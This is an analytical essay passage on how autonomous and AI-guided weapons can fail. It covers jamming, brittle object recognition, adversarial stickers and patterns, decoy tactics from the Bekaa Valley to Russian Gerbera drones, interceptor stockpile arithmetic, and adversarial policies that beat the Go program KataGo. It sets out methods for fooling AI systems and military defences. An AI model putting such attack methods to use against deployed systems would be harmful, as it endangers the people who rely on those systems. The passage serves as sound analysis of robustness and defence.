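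RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* explains that a receiver can resist jamming by working out which direction the jamming comes from and ignoring signals from there, provided it can still pick up enough satellites in other directions. Several jammers in different places make this harder, and countering them takes an antenna with more elements. Russia's Kometa antennas for glide bombs went from four elements to eight, then twelve, and Ukrainian intelligence says factories are now producing a version with sixteen.

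In *У 2026 році російські КАБи суттєво збільшили точність ударів* (2026), the Ukrainian data journalist Drozdova tried to measure the accuracy of Russian guided bombs from satellite images. Soldiers mostly shelter in tree lines and villages, so accurate bombs should leave fewer craters in open fields. In an area near Selydove in June 2025, she counted 704 craters, 285 of them outside fields. Random bombing would have put about 218 outside fields, so the ratio of actual to expected craters was 1.3. On the Huliaipole front between May and July 2026, the ratio was between nearly 2 and 3.5, according to Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026), an English summary of her study.

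Her method is rough, as she acknowledges, because she does not know what the bombs were aimed at. The Huliaipole area must also have had more open ground, which pushes the ratio up, since the ratio near Selydove could not have exceeded 3.2 even if every bomb had landed outside the fields. The extra open ground probably does not explain such a large change. The ratio fell slightly between May and July, perhaps because Ukrainian jammers were catching up again.

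The duration of an advantage therefore matters as much as its size. Ukrainian officials told the Post that they expected weapons that still worked in 2024 to become less effective within a year. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, estimated that a new weapon stays at its peak for about two weeks.

### Conditions missing from the training data

Software that recognises objects learns from examples, and it may fail on things that look different from them. Engineers call software brittle when it performs well in expected conditions but fails suddenly outside them.

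In his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre recounts a well-known example of brittleness that he heard from Phil Root, an official at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Engineers spent about a week training a robot to detect approaching people, using US Marines who walked around in front of it. Eight Marines then tried to reach it undetected from 300 metres away. Two somersaulted the whole distance, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a small fir tree. The robot detected none of the eight. This is one anecdote about one prototype, but the Marines needed no technical knowledge to fool it, only ways of approaching that its training had not covered.

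In 2019 Andrei Barbu and colleagues at MIT measured the same weakness in a larger experiment with household objects. Their test set, ObjectNet, contains 50,000 photographs of these objects in unusual places and at odd angles, such as a chair lying on its back. Leading image-recognition systems scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on these than on the standard test. The gap has since shrunk. In 2021 OpenAI's CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images, recognised 72 per cent of the ObjectNet pictures, against 33 per cent for an older system with the same score on the standard test.

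More varied data can solve much of this problem, at least for chairs. But armed forces have far fewer pictures of enemy vehicles than there are of furniture on the internet, and the enemy can change how its vehicles look.

### Objects altered to fool a machine

An adversarial input is an object or signal deliberately altered to make a machine misread it. The alteration may look trivial to a person. Image-recognition software reacts to patterns that people ignore, and an attacker who has a copy of the software, or a similar program, can use a computer to search for the pattern that causes the largest error.

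Early experiments altered image files. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes one from 2015 in which software took pictures that looked to people like television static or wavy lines and identified them as animals and other objects, with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. Scharre worried more about how strange the mistakes were than how many there were, because an operator cannot predict errors that no person would make. A rule such as "fire only above 99 per cent confidence" would not have stopped these errors.

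Two experiments published in 2018 found that these tricks can also work on real objects, which a weapon sees from changing distances and angles. Anish Athalye and colleagues at MIT printed a plastic turtle with a specially designed surface pattern and photographed it 100 times from different viewpoints. The software classified it as a rifle in 82 of the pictures and as a turtle in two. Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Their software, which had scored 91 per cent on its ordinary test, classified the sign as a speed limit sign in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8 per cent of the video frames filmed from a moving car. In both cases the researchers had full access to the software, which an enemy would usually lack.

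Engineers have made recognition software harder to fool, but their methods also make it less accurate on normal pictures and don't remove the weakness. Brian Bartoldson and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reported one of the strongest results in 2024, on a standard set of tiny pictures. Their program correctly classified about 94 per cent of the normal pictures and 74 per cent of those an attacker had altered within a fixed limit. People also struggled with some of the altered pictures, so part of the remaining gap may be impossible to close.

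Commercial products have proved harder to fool than laboratory programs. In 2025 Ningfei Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, tested published attacks on the sign-recognition systems of cars on sale. One attack succeeded every time against one function of one car, but most of the attacks did not carry over to other models, and the overall success rate was much lower than earlier papers had suggested. One likely reason is that many of the cars remember a sign once they have detected it. An attacker who wants to hide a sign must therefore fool the car almost continuously, while one who wants the car to see a nonexistent sign needs to succeed only briefly.

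If weapons worked the same way, memory would make them harder to fool by hiding real targets but easier to fool with false ones. An army could also keep changing its methods to defeat the latest software, which drivers do not do with road signs. The experiments on cars therefore probably overstate how hard it would be for a determined army to fool a weapon, though they still give good reason to doubt that a few stickers would stop a modern one.

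There is less evidence on radar. Researchers have often fooled programs that classify radar images by changing the stored image, but a vehicle may not be able to produce the same change in a real radar's echo, and physical trials are rare. A weapon that compares a camera image with a radar echo and a heat signature is harder to deceive than one with a single sensor, for the same reason that two independent sources helped F-15 pilots over Iraq.

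### Drones that steer themselves at the end

Jamming is also the best argument for giving machines more to do. Most of the small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, whose pilots watch live video through goggles and steer by radio. Jammers often protect the target, and hills or buildings block the signal as the drone descends, so pilots tend to lose the video in the last few hundred metres, when they need it most.

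If the pilot marks the target on the screen before a jammer cuts the radio link, software on the drone can still guide it to the target. The software stores what the target looks like, finds it again in each new video frame, and steers to keep it in the centre of the picture.

In 2024 a Ukrainian official disclosed that the country was using dozens of such systems. The Christian Science Monitor's *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat* reported that drones with these systems were far more likely to hit their targets in early tests, but that only a small proportion of Ukraine's drones had them. Max Makarchuk, who led work on AI at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology agency, gave figures to Reuters in July 2024. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the British research institute RUSI published figures in February 2025 after fieldwork in Ukraine, and Kateryna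 Bondar of CSIS published hers a month later.

| Source | Hit rate with a pilot steering all the way | Hit rate with self-steering at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Makarchuk | 30–50%, and as low as 10% for new pilots | About 80% (a forecast) |
| Watling and Reynolds | 20–40% reach the target | Not given |
| Bondar | 10–20% | 70–80% |

By Bondar's figures, a unit needs five to ten ordinary drones for each hit but only one or two self-steering ones. If those figures are right, the gain comes from reliability, not from faster decisions.

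The figures in the right-hand column deserve some suspicion, because Makarchuk was promoting the technology and Bondar relied largely on people who develop or use it. Nobody has published a trial in which the same pilots attacked similar targets with and without the software. Units that receive new equipment first may also be better than average. But even if the true rate were 50 per cent, self-steering would roughly double the rate that Watling and Reynolds found, and both armies would probably not invest so heavily in it if it did not help.

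These drones do not meet the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, however, because a pilot has already chosen the target. The machine has to track one vehicle for a few seconds, but it does not have to decide whether the vehicle is hostile. It can still go wrong, for instance by switching to a similar vehicle nearby after smoke hides the first one, and the pilot can no longer call off the attack if civilians appear. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that objections to one military use of AI do not automatically apply to another, and they treat steering in the last stretch of flight separately from systems that are autonomous throughout an engagement. Likewise, a drone's success at following a marked tank is weak evidence that it could be trusted to search a village for tanks.

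An army can also counter jamming without removing the pilot. Clark, another analyst at the Hudson Institute, writes that both sides have turned to cameras or radars on drones, sometimes with an operator connected by fibre-optic cable. A cable cannot be jammed and leaves the pilot in control until impact, although it adds weight and can snag. Zoria (2026), in *Russia is launching a faster Geran-5 at Ukraine*, relays a report that a Russian drone can now steer by images of the ground below, which satellite jamming would not affect. Ukrainian officials have not confirmed the report.

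### The same error in every machine

Scharre, a former US Army Ranger then at the Center for a New American Security, accepted that an autonomous weapon might make fewer mistakes than a person. But he worried that identical machines would make the same mistakes at the same time because they share flaws, whereas people's errors vary.

If 100 crews each have an independent 1 per cent chance of mistaking a certain friendly vehicle for an enemy one, on average one crew gets it wrong, and the chance that five or more do is about one in 300. If 100 copies of a program do the job instead, and the program has a 1 per cent chance of containing a flaw that causes this mistake, the average is still one mistake, but there is a 1 per cent chance that all 100 machines fire on their own side. An army can survive occasional errors but might not survive 100 at once. An enemy who finds the flaw also has reason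 to wait until many machines are in range before using it.

Scharre also considers how much damage faulty weapons can do before anyone can stop them. He compares weapons that could all use the same faulty seeker, a sensor that homes in on radars. A HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a pilot has picked, so if its seeker confuses friendly radars with enemy ones, it can do little damage, and the pilot need not fire another. A Harpy searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours and has more chances to find the wrong radar, though it can only hit one. A reusable drone that fired without approval could keep attacking the wrong radars until it ran out of missiles. If 20 such drones carried four missiles each and had lost contact with their base, one fault could cause 80 wrong attacks.

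He thinks the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 support his argument, even though people failed to prevent them, because soldiers could at least halt the batteries afterwards. The conditions that led to the Tornado being shot down might well have recurred. He also cites eight F-22 fighters whose computers all shut down when they crossed the International Date Line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Testers had not thought to check how the software would behave there, and the pilots nearly lost their aircraft.

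People vary less than this argument assumes, though. Patriot crews all learned the same habit of trusting the display, and the fault in the Gettysburg's identification system affected other ships too. If operators simply approve whatever the software proposes, a fleet in semi-automatic mode can repeat one error almost as consistently as an autonomous one, but more slowly. Machines are also easier to correct once someone finds the flaw, because engineers can fix every copy with one update, whereas the Army spent years trying to change how Patriot crews thought. Both points weaken Scharre's comparison, but neither limits the damage in the minutes before anyone understands what is going wrong.

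### Recent failures in American tests

Several American systems have failed in tests with no enemy interference. Reuters reported in August 2025 that two autonomous boats had collided the month before in a US Navy test off California. One stalled, and the other ran into it and vaulted over its deck. In an earlier incident, an autonomous boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. People familiar with the events blamed software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and the separate software steering them.

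The Wall Street Journal described a more widespread failure in November 2025. During a Navy exercise that May, more than a dozen boats running software from Anduril, an American arms company, rejected their instructions and stopped in the water. Sailors warned in a report that continuing this way could lead to deaths. The boats had idled as a safety measure, which is a much better way to fail than firing, but in a battle a dozen motionless boats would be easy targets. The incident is also the kind of shared failure Scharre had in mind.

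Reuters reported that two of Anduril's Altius drones crashed in Air Force tests in Florida in 2025. According to The Wall Street Journal, Ukrainian soldiers stopped using Altius in 2024 because the drones crashed and missed their targets. The Journal also reported that an earlier Anduril drone had struggled against Russian jamming. Anduril replied that failures are a normal part of developing weapons quickly.

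Tests are meant to find faults before weapons are used in battle, and newspapers rarely report the tests that go well, so these incidents cannot show how often such systems fail. But most of the incidents involved moving from one place to another, which is easier than recognising an enemy, and nobody was jamming the signals in the American tests.

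## Decoys and baited responses

A decoy can succeed against a machine or crew that works exactly as intended, whereas false navigation signals and doctored road signs make a machine go wrong. If an air-defence battery always switches on its radar and fires when something flies towards it, an enemy who knows this can choose when it transmits and fires. The radar's signal reveals the battery's position. Each missile fired at a cheap drone leaves one fewer for the bomber behind it, and a crew busy with the drone may miss the bomber altogether.

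### Syrian missiles in the Bekaa Valley

Israel used bait of this kind in the 1973 war, after Arab air defences had destroyed 80 of its aircraft, a quarter of its air force, in the first few days. A U.S. Air Force doctrine paper describes how Israel flew jet-powered target drones at the defences to make crews reveal their radars, missiles and guns. Israeli signals-intelligence units recorded each one's location and signal characteristics.

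On 9 June 1982 Israel used the same method against Syrian missile batteries in the Bekaa Valley, in eastern Lebanon. Many of them had the SA-6, a Soviet-built radar-guided missile. According to *Operation Mole Cricket 19*, an article on the website of MiGFlug, a company that sells jet flights, Israel kept at least two camera drones over the valley to locate each battery, then sent decoy drones into the missiles' range. Syrian crews turned on their radars and reportedly fired 57 SA-6s without hitting anything. An SA-6 battery normally has 12 missiles ready to fire, so 57 would be the full load of almost five batteries. The camera drones picked up the radar signals and relayed them to Israeli radar planes, which gave the attackers up-to-date targets.

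The figure of 57 is doubtful. MiGFlug's count of destroyed batteries is 29 in this article but 17 of 19 in *Mole Cricket 19*, perhaps because the articles cover different days. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Bekaa Valley War* (2002), a better source, reports that Israel destroyed 19 batteries with no losses. Decoys were only part of the reason Israel succeeded. Israeli pilots had rehearsed against mock batteries in the Negev desert and had flown over Lebanon for years, and the Syrian forces had serious weaknesses. Still, reacting faster to the decoys would only have made the Syrian crews reveal their radars and empty their launchers sooner.

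### Iraqi radars in 1991

Before the 1991 Gulf War, the US Air Force acquired 44 BQM-74Cs, small jet drones that imitated enemy aircraft in target practice, and converted them into decoys, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Northrop BQM-74C*. Crews launched 37 of them, mostly in groups of three, to divert attention from the second wave of attacks on Iraq. dstorm.eu, a website about the war, reports that Iraqi aircraft intercepted one group. The others flew more than 500 kilometres in about 48 minutes, then circled Baghdad for up to 20 minutes. When Iraqi radars searched for them, coalition aircraft fired anti-radiation missiles at the radars. Navy pilots dropped smaller decoys from their aircraft for the same purpose.

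In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Electronic Storm*, the US air commander recalled that Iraq then "fired thousands and thousands of surface-to-air missiles" and brought down about ten aircraft. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, Iraq needed 200 or more missiles for each aircraft. He also said that Iraqi crews often just shot missiles into the air. A crew that expects an anti-radiation missile has good reason to keep its radar off, but a radar-guided missile fired with the radar off has little chance of hitting, so the coalition benefited whether or not the crews turned on their radars.

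His numbers were an impression, and he credited electronic countermeasures and the aircraft that hunted radars, so the decoys' own contribution is unknown. The museum says the decoys significantly reduced losses but doesn't say by how much. Bait can also provoke an unwanted reaction. Arms Control Wonk's *Scathe Mean in Desert Storm* (2015) points out that the launch unit was of a type that normally had nuclear-armed cruise missiles, and suggests that an observer could have misread its arrival in Saudi Arabia.

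### Decoys in the raids on Ukraine

Russia uses decoys in far greater numbers. In July 2024 a Ukrainian intelligence official told Reuters that Russia had begun adding two new types of drone, made of materials such as foam plastic and plywood, to its raids. They cost perhaps $10,000 each, according to the report in The Express Tribune (2024). One type had a camera and a Ukrainian SIM card and sent back pictures showing where Ukraine's mobile air-defence teams were. The Ukrainian expert Kovalenko said in Ukrinform's *Enemy now using more decoy drones than Shaheds* that the decoys were hard to identify quickly and forced Ukraine to use significantly more ammunition.

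The most common decoys are now the Gerbera and the Parodiya, which fly among Shaheds, the Iranian-designed attack drones that Russia builds under the name Geran. According to Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month*, a Gerbera costs $2,000 to $3,000 and a Shahed $50,000 to $70,000, and decoys make up 35 to 40 per cent of the drones in large raids.

Monthly totals allow a comparison over time. Kyiv Post published an estimate for autumn 2024. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) and the Institute for Science and International Security's *Monthly Analysis Of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* provide the next two counts. For October 2026, *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks* (Rushton, 2026) gives the Ukrainian air force's total for all drones, and *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones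 in October 2026* (UA.News, 2026) gives the general staff's figure for Shahed types alone.

| Month | Drones launched | Decoys | Decoys' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | about 2,300 | 1,150–1,380 | 50–60% |
| December 2025 | 5,131 | 2,066 | 40% |
| April 2026 | 6,583 | 2,248 | 34% |
| October 2026 | over 8,740 | about 2,270 | 26% |

The October figure for decoys is what remains after subtracting the Shaheds, so it may include a few other types. The number of decoys has hardly changed since late 2025, but their share has fallen because Russia now launches many more attack drones.

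More recent figures give only an upper limit on the share of decoys. Russia launched more than 1,900 drones between 22 and 28 November 2026, of which 1,126 were jet-powered Shaheds, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. Decoys therefore made up at most 41 per cent of the drones launched that week. In the raid that ended on 29 November, 93 of 140 drones were jet-powered, so at most 34 per cent were decoys. If decoys made up about half of the slower drones, as they did in October, their share was closer to one in five that week and one in six in that raid.

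The jets also make it easier to sort attack drones from decoys. A Gerbera cannot keep up with a jet that flies at up to 600 kilometres an hour, so an object moving at that speed is almost certainly an attack drone. Slower objects are harder to identify, and about half of them were decoys in October.

### What forty interceptors can do

Suppose a raid has 20 real drones and 80 decoys, and the defence has 40 interceptors that never miss. If the defence cannot tell drones from decoys, it shoots down 40 of the 100 objects. On average, eight of those are real drones, and the other 12 real drones get through.

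Suppose the defence now uses software to sort the objects before firing, and engages 80 per cent of the real drones and 20 per cent of the decoys. Of its 32 interceptors, 16 go to real drones and 16 to decoys, so it stops 16 real drones, twice as many as before.

Firing faster would change neither result. A defence that launches all 40 interceptors in one minute stops eight drones, the same number as one that takes ten minutes, because both run out of capacity, like the missile defences in Hughes's salvo equation. Speed matters only if the drones arrive before the defence has finished firing. A crew that can launch only 25 interceptors in time stops five real drones, so a faster system would help it. But if sorting takes so long that the defence launches only 20 interceptors, it still stops ten drones, more than the eight it would stop by firing all 40 without sorting.

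The advantage of sorting depends on how many interceptors there are. In the table, the defence stops slightly more than 16 drones with 40 interceptors because it fires any spare ones at objects the software had dismissed.

| Interceptors | Real drones stopped without sorting | Real drones stopped with sorting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 5 |
| 20 | 4 | 10 |
| 40 | 8 | 16.5 |
| 70 | 14 | 18.2 |
| 100 | 20 | 20 |

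Decoys are a cheap way to get more Shaheds through when the defence cannot tell the two apart. At the middle of Frontliner's price ranges, 20 Shaheds cost $1.2 million and 80 Gerbera decoys cost $200,000. Without the decoys, 40 interceptors would stop every Shahed. Adding the decoys raises the cost of the raid by a sixth and gets 12 Shaheds through. If the attacker spent the $200,000 on three more Shaheds instead, the defence would stop those too.

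The attacker can also exploit the software by making his decoys more realistic. If the software targets 60 per cent of them instead of 20, it has 64 targets, of which 16 are real. The 40 interceptors then stop only ten real drones.

Ukraine's situation is less extreme than the example. If only 25 of 100 objects are decoys, as in October, 40 interceptors stop 30 of the 75 real drones without sorting and about 37 with it, a gain of less than a quarter. When most of the objects are real, adding interceptors helps more than improving sorting.

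### Interceptor stocks and the war with Iran

The limit of 40 interceptors was an assumption, but real stocks are also limited. Between the start of the US war with Iran on 28 February 2026 and the end of July, the combined US stock of Patriot interceptors and THAADs, which stop ballistic missiles at higher altitude, fell from almost 2,800 to about 1,100. These are CSIS estimates, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is running low on advanced defensive missiles* (2026). Before the war, factories made about 620 Patriots and 96 THAADs a year, so US forces used more than two years' production in five months.

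One attack can use up a large part of that. During an Iranian ballistic missile attack on Jordan, US forces fired 60 to 70 Patriots and more than a dozen THAADs, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Yeni Şafak's *US expends 70+ interceptors in single Iranian strike on Jordan*. The Patriots alone were more than a month's output. Iran's warheads split into several projectiles as they approached, which gave the defence more objects to deal with, much as decoys would. Some of the projectiles hit fighter jets and other aircraft at an air base.

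The exact US stock of interceptors is secret, and estimates differ. Officials told the Journal that US forces had fired about 1,700 Patriots and more than 200 THAADs by mid-July, but CSIS's figures imply a combined total of about 1,700 by the end of that month. ABC News' *US stockpile of Patriot interceptors diminished by some 65%, think tank estimates* (2026) gives the CSIS estimate for Patriots alone. In December 2026, Sada El-Balad's *نيويورك تايمز*, an Egyptian summary of a New York Times report, put the number used at more than 1,500 and the number left at under 1,700. A Pentagon spokesman called reports of depletion "completely false", but the department's inspector general found "strategic inventory shortfalls".

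The shortage began before the war with Iran. In December 2025, General Randy George, then the US Army's chief of staff, warned that stocks would stay strategically low until 2030, according to a CBS News report relayed by Antena 3's *Fostul șef al Armatei SUA, demis de Pentagon, a avertizat*. He cited deliveries to Ukraine, the defence of Israel and slow production. The war made the shortage worse, which probably weakened Ukraine's missile defence. Ukrainian forces intercepted 37 per cent of Russian ballistic missiles in the first quarter of 2026 but only 17 per cent in April. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation, thinks the fall is likely linked to the use of Patriots against Iran.

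As far as is known, US forces fired most of these interceptors at real missiles and drones. The war is therefore evidence of how quickly a defence can use up its stocks, but only indirect evidence of what decoys could do to it.

### Firing unpredictably

A defender can counter bait by making its response harder to predict. Suppose its battery must decide whether to fire at a single approaching object, and the enemy chooses whether to send a decoy or an armed drone. The defender loses 1 if it fires at a decoy, because it wastes a missile and exposes its position, and 3 if it lets an armed drone through. It loses nothing in the other two outcomes.

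If the battery always fires, an enemy who knows this sends only decoys, and the defender loses 1 each time. If it never fires, the enemy sends only armed drones, and the defender loses 3 each time. If it fires at random three times in four, the defender loses 0.75 on average whether the enemy sends a decoy or an armed drone, so the enemy gains nothing from knowing the rule.

That reduces the defender's loss by a quarter, but the benefit shrinks when an armed drone can do much more harm. If letting one through means a loss of 20, the best rule is to fire 20 times in 21, which reduces the defender's loss by only about 5 per cent. A commander would also find it hard to tell a bombed town that its defences had held fire at random. A defence can be unpredictable with smaller losses by changing which battery responds, moving launchers after they fire, or tracking the object with a second radar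 so that the main one stays silent.

Autonomous weapons have a particular weakness here, because software with a fixed rule treats identical objects identically. An enemy can vary the size, speed or course of his decoys and watch which ones draw fire, and a single flight of each may be enough to show him how the weapon responds. The weapon could instead fire at random at 80 per cent of the objects it takes for real and 20 per cent of those it takes for decoys. It would then be only four times as likely to ignore an object it took for a decoy as one it took for real. Over three flights, it would be 64 times as likely to ignore the apparent decoy every time, so randomness slows the enemy's learning but doesn't stop it. A computer would follow such a rule more faithfully than a tired crew, if its designers included one.

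### Cheap interceptors

A defence can also use interceptors so cheap that wasting one on a decoy hardly matters. As with a doubtful Patriot shot, the defender weighs the harm a real target might do against the cost of firing, which here is the cost of the interceptor. Suppose a real drone does $500,000 of damage on average and one object in five is real. Shooting at an unidentified object then prevents $100,000 of damage on average, which easily justifies a $5,000 interceptor but not a $1 million one. In a shortage, an expensive interceptor is worth more than its price, because it may be the only thing that can stop a ballistic missile later.

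The supply of interceptors matters as much as their price. Frontliner reports that Russia planned to build about 60,000 attack drones and 50,000 decoys in 2026, or about 300 a day in total. The 620 Patriot interceptors that American factories made in 2025 would last about two days against that many targets, even if none missed.

Ukraine has therefore built small drones that hunt other drones. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that these interceptors flew nearly 55 per cent more missions in March 2026 than in February and had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones by May. Jamming also helps because it uses no ammunition. In the last full week of November, Ukrainian forces shot down or jammed 91 per cent of the slower drones, decoys included. At that rate, decoys no longer helped many slow Shaheds get through, though they still took up the defenders' time.

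Russia responded with faster drones. It launched about 350 jet-powered drones in June, 1,500 in July and more than 4,000 in October, and most cheap interceptors were not designed to catch them. The share of drones that Ukraine intercepted fell from 90.1 per cent in June to 86.8 per cent in July, mainly because of the faster models, according to Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor*, which attributes 160 additional hits to the drop. In October Ukraine stopped 89 per cent of ordinary Shaheds but only 66 per cent of jet-powered ones. Speed does help here, but Ukraine lacks faster interceptors, and faster decisions would only partly make up for that. Its fighter jets now do much of the intercepting, and UA.News' *Ukraine's Air Defense Forces Shoot Down 60–80% of Russian Jet Drones* lists a missile shortage among the remaining problems. Ukraine has also changed its fighter tactics and armed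 other aircraft to make interception cheaper, according to a RUSI study described by Breaking Defense (2026).

### Holding fire

Defenders can't safely save ammunition by ignoring drones that look like decoys, because some decoys are armed. Yurii Ihnat of the Ukrainian air force warns in Ukrinform's *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones* that Gerberas can carry explosives. Ukrinform also reported an Associated Press finding that the Russian factory that makes decoys had begun producing drones with thermobaric warheads, which create intense heat and pressure. Ukrainian military intelligence has since described the Gerbera-2, a larger version with a 25-kilogram warhead and a range of 1,200 kilometres. Rushton reports that, according to the agency, one turned up on Poland's Baltic coast in mid-September 2026.

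Arming decoys makes it less useful to sort them from real drones. In the example with 40 interceptors, suppose that a quarter of the 80 decoys carry warheads as harmful as a real drone's, for a total of 40 dangerous objects. Firing without sorting now stops 16 of them on average, while the software, with its 32 shots, stops 20. If half the decoys are armed, both stop 24. If all are armed, firing without sorting stops 40 and the software stops 32, because it leaves eight interceptors unused. An attacker can therefore put warheads in a few decoys to make the defence shoot at all of them. Each warhead adds cost and weight to a drone meant to be cheap. A Gerbera's warhead is also smaller than a Shahed's, so the software keeps more of its advantage than this count suggests.

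Firing quickly at everything is right when the defence has more interceptors than the enemy has objects to send, and can replace them before the next raid. It is also right when one miss would be a disaster, such as a nuclear warhead reaching a city, or when the whole raid would get through while the defence sorted real threats from decoys. In each case the sky must be free of friendly aircraft and airliners, and the defence must be able to accept the risk of revealing its position. A team with a van of interceptor drones can fire and drive away, but a Patriot battery has a large radar that is hard to hide and expensive to replace, so it has more reason to wait until another system has checked the target.

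## Simple tactics that beat superhuman game-playing AI

Israeli planners worked out which decoys would make Syrian crews switch on their radars. A computer can also search for such tricks by playing against a copy of an AI system until it finds behaviour that makes the system blunder. Researchers call the result an adversarial policy, a way of playing trained to beat one particular opponent. Most of the evidence comes from games, where wins are easy to count.

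### Training an attacker

Many game-playing programs learn by self-play. A program starts with random moves, plays millions of games against copies of itself, and gradually favours the moves that lead to wins. One might expect this to remove weaknesses, since the copies should exploit them.

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues tested that expectation on simulated robots that had learned simple sports by self-play. They froze the software of one robot, the victim, so that it stopped learning, and had an attacker play it repeatedly without being able to look inside that software. The attacker earned a reward for winning and a penalty for losing or drawing, but nothing for playing the game as intended. Because a frozen victim always follows the same rules, the attacker can treat it as part of its surroundings and learn to beat it with ordinary training methods.

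In one of the games, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker won 47 per cent of the time. The attacker, playing as the blocker, won 86 per cent of the time without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner usually fell over without being touched. Training the attacker took less than 3 per cent as many time steps as training the runner.

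The researchers then hid the blocker's position from the runner. The blinded runner beat the attacker 99 per cent of the time, although it lost to a normal blocker more often than before. The attacker's earlier wins had therefore depended on the runner seeing its position. A blocker that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1 per cent of the time, so odd behaviour alone was not enough to win.

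Retraining the runner against this attacker cut the attacker's win rate to about 10 per cent. But when the researchers trained a new attacker against the retrained runner, it won at least as often as the old one had, this time by lying down and tripping the runner. These robots were clumsy, however, so their weakness might have come from a lack of skill.

### Beating KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to control more of the board. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one, and KataGo, a free program, is even stronger, according to Tseng (2023) in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*.

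Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained attackers against a frozen copy of KataGo. An attacker could run KataGo's neural network on any position to predict its reply, but could not see the numbers inside the network. An untrained attacker would lose every game to the full program and learn slowly, so the researchers started with an early, weaker version of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the attacker improved.

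A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the researchers' first attacker exploited this by luring KataGo into passing while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules. This worked in 99.9 per cent of games, but only when KataGo did little or no looking ahead. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing too early, the attacker lost all 1,000 games. They then repeated the training against the patched program and found a much more serious flaw.

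In the new attack, called the cyclic attack, the attacker places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, as an amateur would, but its network rates the ring as safe. KataGo therefore plays elsewhere until the attacker captures the ring and wins. According to *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online essay, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent until a move or two before the capture, when it is far too late to save the ring. A confidence threshold would therefore not have helped, as with the altered pictures.

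The attacker that beat KataGo plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it. Testing KataGo only against strong players would not have revealed the flaw, because strong players did not play this way. KataGo had been widely used since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited the flaw before.

They estimated that training the attacker took 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, later put the share at 10 per cent, using a higher estimate of the computing used to train KataGo.

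### Giving KataGo longer

KataGo's network suggests moves immediately, and the program then searches possible continuations before choosing one of them. Wang and colleagues could set how many positions it examined per move, which let them directly test whether more time fixes the flaw. They estimated that KataGo is already much stronger than any human when it examines 4,096 positions per move.

| Positions KataGo examined per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
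|---|---|---|
| None beyond the network's first choice | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

When KataGo searched about 2,400 times as many positions, its win rate rose from 3 to 28 per cent. The last two rows cover only 50 games each, so the true figures could easily be ten points higher or lower, but KataGo clearly did better with more search and still lost most games. The attacker examined only 600 positions per move throughout.

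Searching ten million positions per move takes more than an hour on a good home computer. At that speed, searching a million takes at least six minutes, and searching 4,096 takes a second or two. A weapon with seconds to decide would be near the top of the table unless it had much faster hardware.

### Other programs and a human attacker

Without further training, the same attacker won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low but surprising for a player that loses to amateurs.

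Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the study, learned the cyclic attack from records of the attacker's games. On a public server, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by someone unconnected to the researchers. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would be enough for a human professional to beat anyone. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reports that he won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without computer help during play. Others have since used the attack to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and two more programs.

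### Three defences

In December 2022 KataGo's developer, David Wu, began starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions containing such rings. By May 2023 the old attacker won none of 50 games against a version that examined just 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47 per cent of its games against the retrained program when it examined 4,096 positions per move.

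Tseng and colleagues tested this defence on later versions of KataGo, and also tested two other defences. In the first, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. The second was a new Go program that used a transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. Wu had suggested that large rings were hard for KataGo to recognise because a convolutional network builds up its picture of the board from small neighbouring patches. A transformer can relate distant points directly. The new program won two of three games against professionals.

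All three defences worked well against the original attacker. The table shows how they did against new attackers and gives each attacker's training compute as a share of its victim's.

| Defended program | Positions examined per move | New attacker's wins | Attacker's training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
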